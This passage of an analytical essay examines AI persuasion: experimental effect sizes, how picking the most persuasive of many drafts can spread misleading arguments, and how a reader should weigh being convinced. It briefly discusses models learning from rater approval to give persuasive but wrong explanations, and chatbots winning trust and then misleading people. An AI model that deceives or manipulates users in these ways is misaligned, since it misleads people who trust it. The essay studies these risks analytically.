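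However, known improvements seem to be running into limits. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a trend across models of 1.6 more points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. At that rate, adding another 15.9 points, the effect of their most persuasive combination, would take about ten billion times as much computing power. Better post-training could achieve the same gain with less computing power. But they also cite communication theories according to which human persuadability has hard psychological limits, and people can read only so many facts in one sitting.

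The null results from real elections reflect exposure and attention as well as the strength of the arguments. Simon, Altay and Mercier think the bottleneck is reaching people rather than producing content. This limits how many people a persuader can influence at once, but has little bearing on how an argument affects someone who reads it closely. It may also limit chatbots less when people seek them out themselves. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections.

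An AI that targets a few powerful people does not need mass exposure. However, moving the average survey answer by ten points is very different from getting a particular executive to take a specific action, and none of the experiments measured anything like the latter.

No argument tested so far has come close to being irresistible, which makes such arguments less likely but doesn't rule them out. The best evidence for doubting them is that even models selected and prompted for persuasion, using data from tens of thousands of conversations, produced effects of an ordinary size. In the longest follow-up, most of the effect had faded within months.

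The best reply to the sceptics starts from their own account of trust. Simon and Altay say that people accept strange truths, such as that continents move, because scientists have earned their trust by being competent and reliable. An AI assistant that gives good answers every day could earn the same trust and then mislead people on questions they can't check. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots that form relationships with people before feeding them misinformation, but set the possibility aside as entirely speculative. Experiments in which people talk to a stranger for ten minutes provide little evidence about this possibility.

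*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the optimization that makes chatbots useful may also give them qualities that bypass people's vigilance, even when nobody means to deceive. This remains a hypothesis, but it identifies a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Human vigilance evolved to judge other humans, so some of the signs that a person is competent and well-meaning may be unreliable for judging a machine.

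### Selection can favour falsehood without overpowering anyone

Selecting arguments for persuasiveness could produce one that overpowers its readers. It could also fill public debate with false arguments, even if each persuades only slightly better than the argument it replaced.

Suppose a persuader writes 12 drafts and publishes the most persuasive one. Suppose also that persuasiveness and accuracy both follow bell curves across drafts, with a hypothetical correlation of −0.2. The published draft is on average 1.63 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical one, so its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 1.63, or about 0.33, standard deviations below average.

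The table shows what happens with more drafts. It assumes that 16 percent of all drafts are seriously misleading and that the persuader can measure persuasiveness perfectly. As in the earlier example of campaign ads, it also assumes that persuasive effects average 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Drafts | Winner's persuasive effect, in points | Change in expected accuracy, in standard deviations | Chance that the winner is seriously misleading |
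|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 16% |
| 12 | 1.8 | −0.33 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.3 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | −0.65 | 36% |

None of these arguments is close to irresistible, since even the best of a thousand changes the minds of fewer than three people in a hundred. But misleading arguments could become more common even if the persuasive gains are small. If every persuader chose the best of 12 drafts, the share of seriously misleading arguments in circulation would rise from about one in six to one in four.

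AI models could learn to deceive people without anyone intending it. Barnes pointed out that AI developers can easily ask people whether an explanation persuaded them, but need an expert to find out whether it is correct. A model trained on people's approval may therefore learn to give persuasive but wrong explanations in subjects where ordinary raters can't recognize the errors. Altman's accidental persuasion could plausibly happen this way too.

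The real correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy probably varies with the subject and the audience, and it could be positive. If readers can check what they read, false arguments will tend to fail, and selection will favour accuracy. With a correlation of +0.2, the most persuasive of 12 drafts would be 0.33 standard deviations more accurate than average. Such cases support the view of Stafford (2025) in *Language models are persuasive* that the models' persuasiveness is a good thing.

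The evidence is mixed on whether more persuasive arguments are less accurate. Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, but telling them to fabricate information did not make them more persuasive. In the quiz experiment's follow-up with DeepSeek v3, AI outperformed humans only when it argued for wrong answers. Perhaps people found it harder than the model did to make a good case for something false.

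Kokotajlo thought it possible but not probable that truth would prevail if every side had powerful persuasion tools. After two decades of widespread internet use, public debate did not seem to have become more accurate. Kokotajlo thought well-chosen rules of debate might still let truth prevail in some areas.

A persuader who cares about accuracy can also protect it while losing little persuasion. Suppose a fact-checker rejects the less accurate half of the 12 drafts, and the persuader publishes the most persuasive of the rest. In the example with a correlation of −0.2, this would reduce persuasion by only about a quarter of a point. Persuaders may not accept even that loss, especially when a rival does not.

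Simon, Altay and Mercier would reply that false arguments still have to reach readers, and that journalists, fact-checkers and experts keep them fairly rare in wealthy democracies. This is a good answer if the false arguments come from fringe websites, but it is less reassuring if a campaign, newspaper or chatbot that people already use is selecting them.

### What finding an argument convincing tells the reader

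Selection also weakens the link between being convinced and being right. By Bayes' rule, the evidence a convincing argument provides depends on how much more often a reader meets one for a true conclusion than for a false one:

odds that the conclusion is true = prior odds × P(convincing argument | true) / P(convincing argument | false)

Suppose a reader finds 60 percent of single arguments for true conclusions convincing, but only 20 percent of those for false ones. The ratio is 3, so a convincing argument should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 75 percent. Now suppose that the persuader would argue for the conclusion whether or not it was true, writes several drafts and shows the reader the most convincing one. If each draft succeeds or fails independently, the results are as follows:

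| Drafts | Chance of a convincing argument if true | Chance if false | Reader's confidence after being convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 66% |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 93% | 52% |

With 12 drafts, the persuader can nearly always find a convincing one, so the reader learns almost nothing about whether the conclusion is true from being convinced. This is close to Alexander's position, even though no individual draft has improved. But drafts for a false conclusion tend to share weak points, so their chances of success are not independent, and a convincing argument is stronger evidence than the table suggests.

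If a persuader had every opportunity to find a good argument and the best one is still weak, the conclusion is probably false. A poor argument from a well-funded campaign is therefore a stronger reason to doubt its conclusion than an equally poor one that a friend made up on the spot.

A reader who discounts the feeling of conviction can still check an argument's dates, calculations and quotations, and the results count as evidence however the persuader found the argument. Reading the best case for the other side also helps, as it did when Alexander compared rival cranks. If an equally determined opponent can produce an equally convincing argument, neither should change the reader's mind much.

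This discount matters most when the persuader has a stake in the answer, could have tried many versions, and is writing about something the reader can't check. Applying it everywhere would be a mistake. If Mercier is right that people already reject too much true information, more general suspicion would make their beliefs worse.

An AI assistant is a hard case because it may have been right hundreds of times before. That record is good evidence about similar questions on which it has no reason to mislead, but much weaker evidence when the assistant, or the company that trained it, would benefit from a particular answer.
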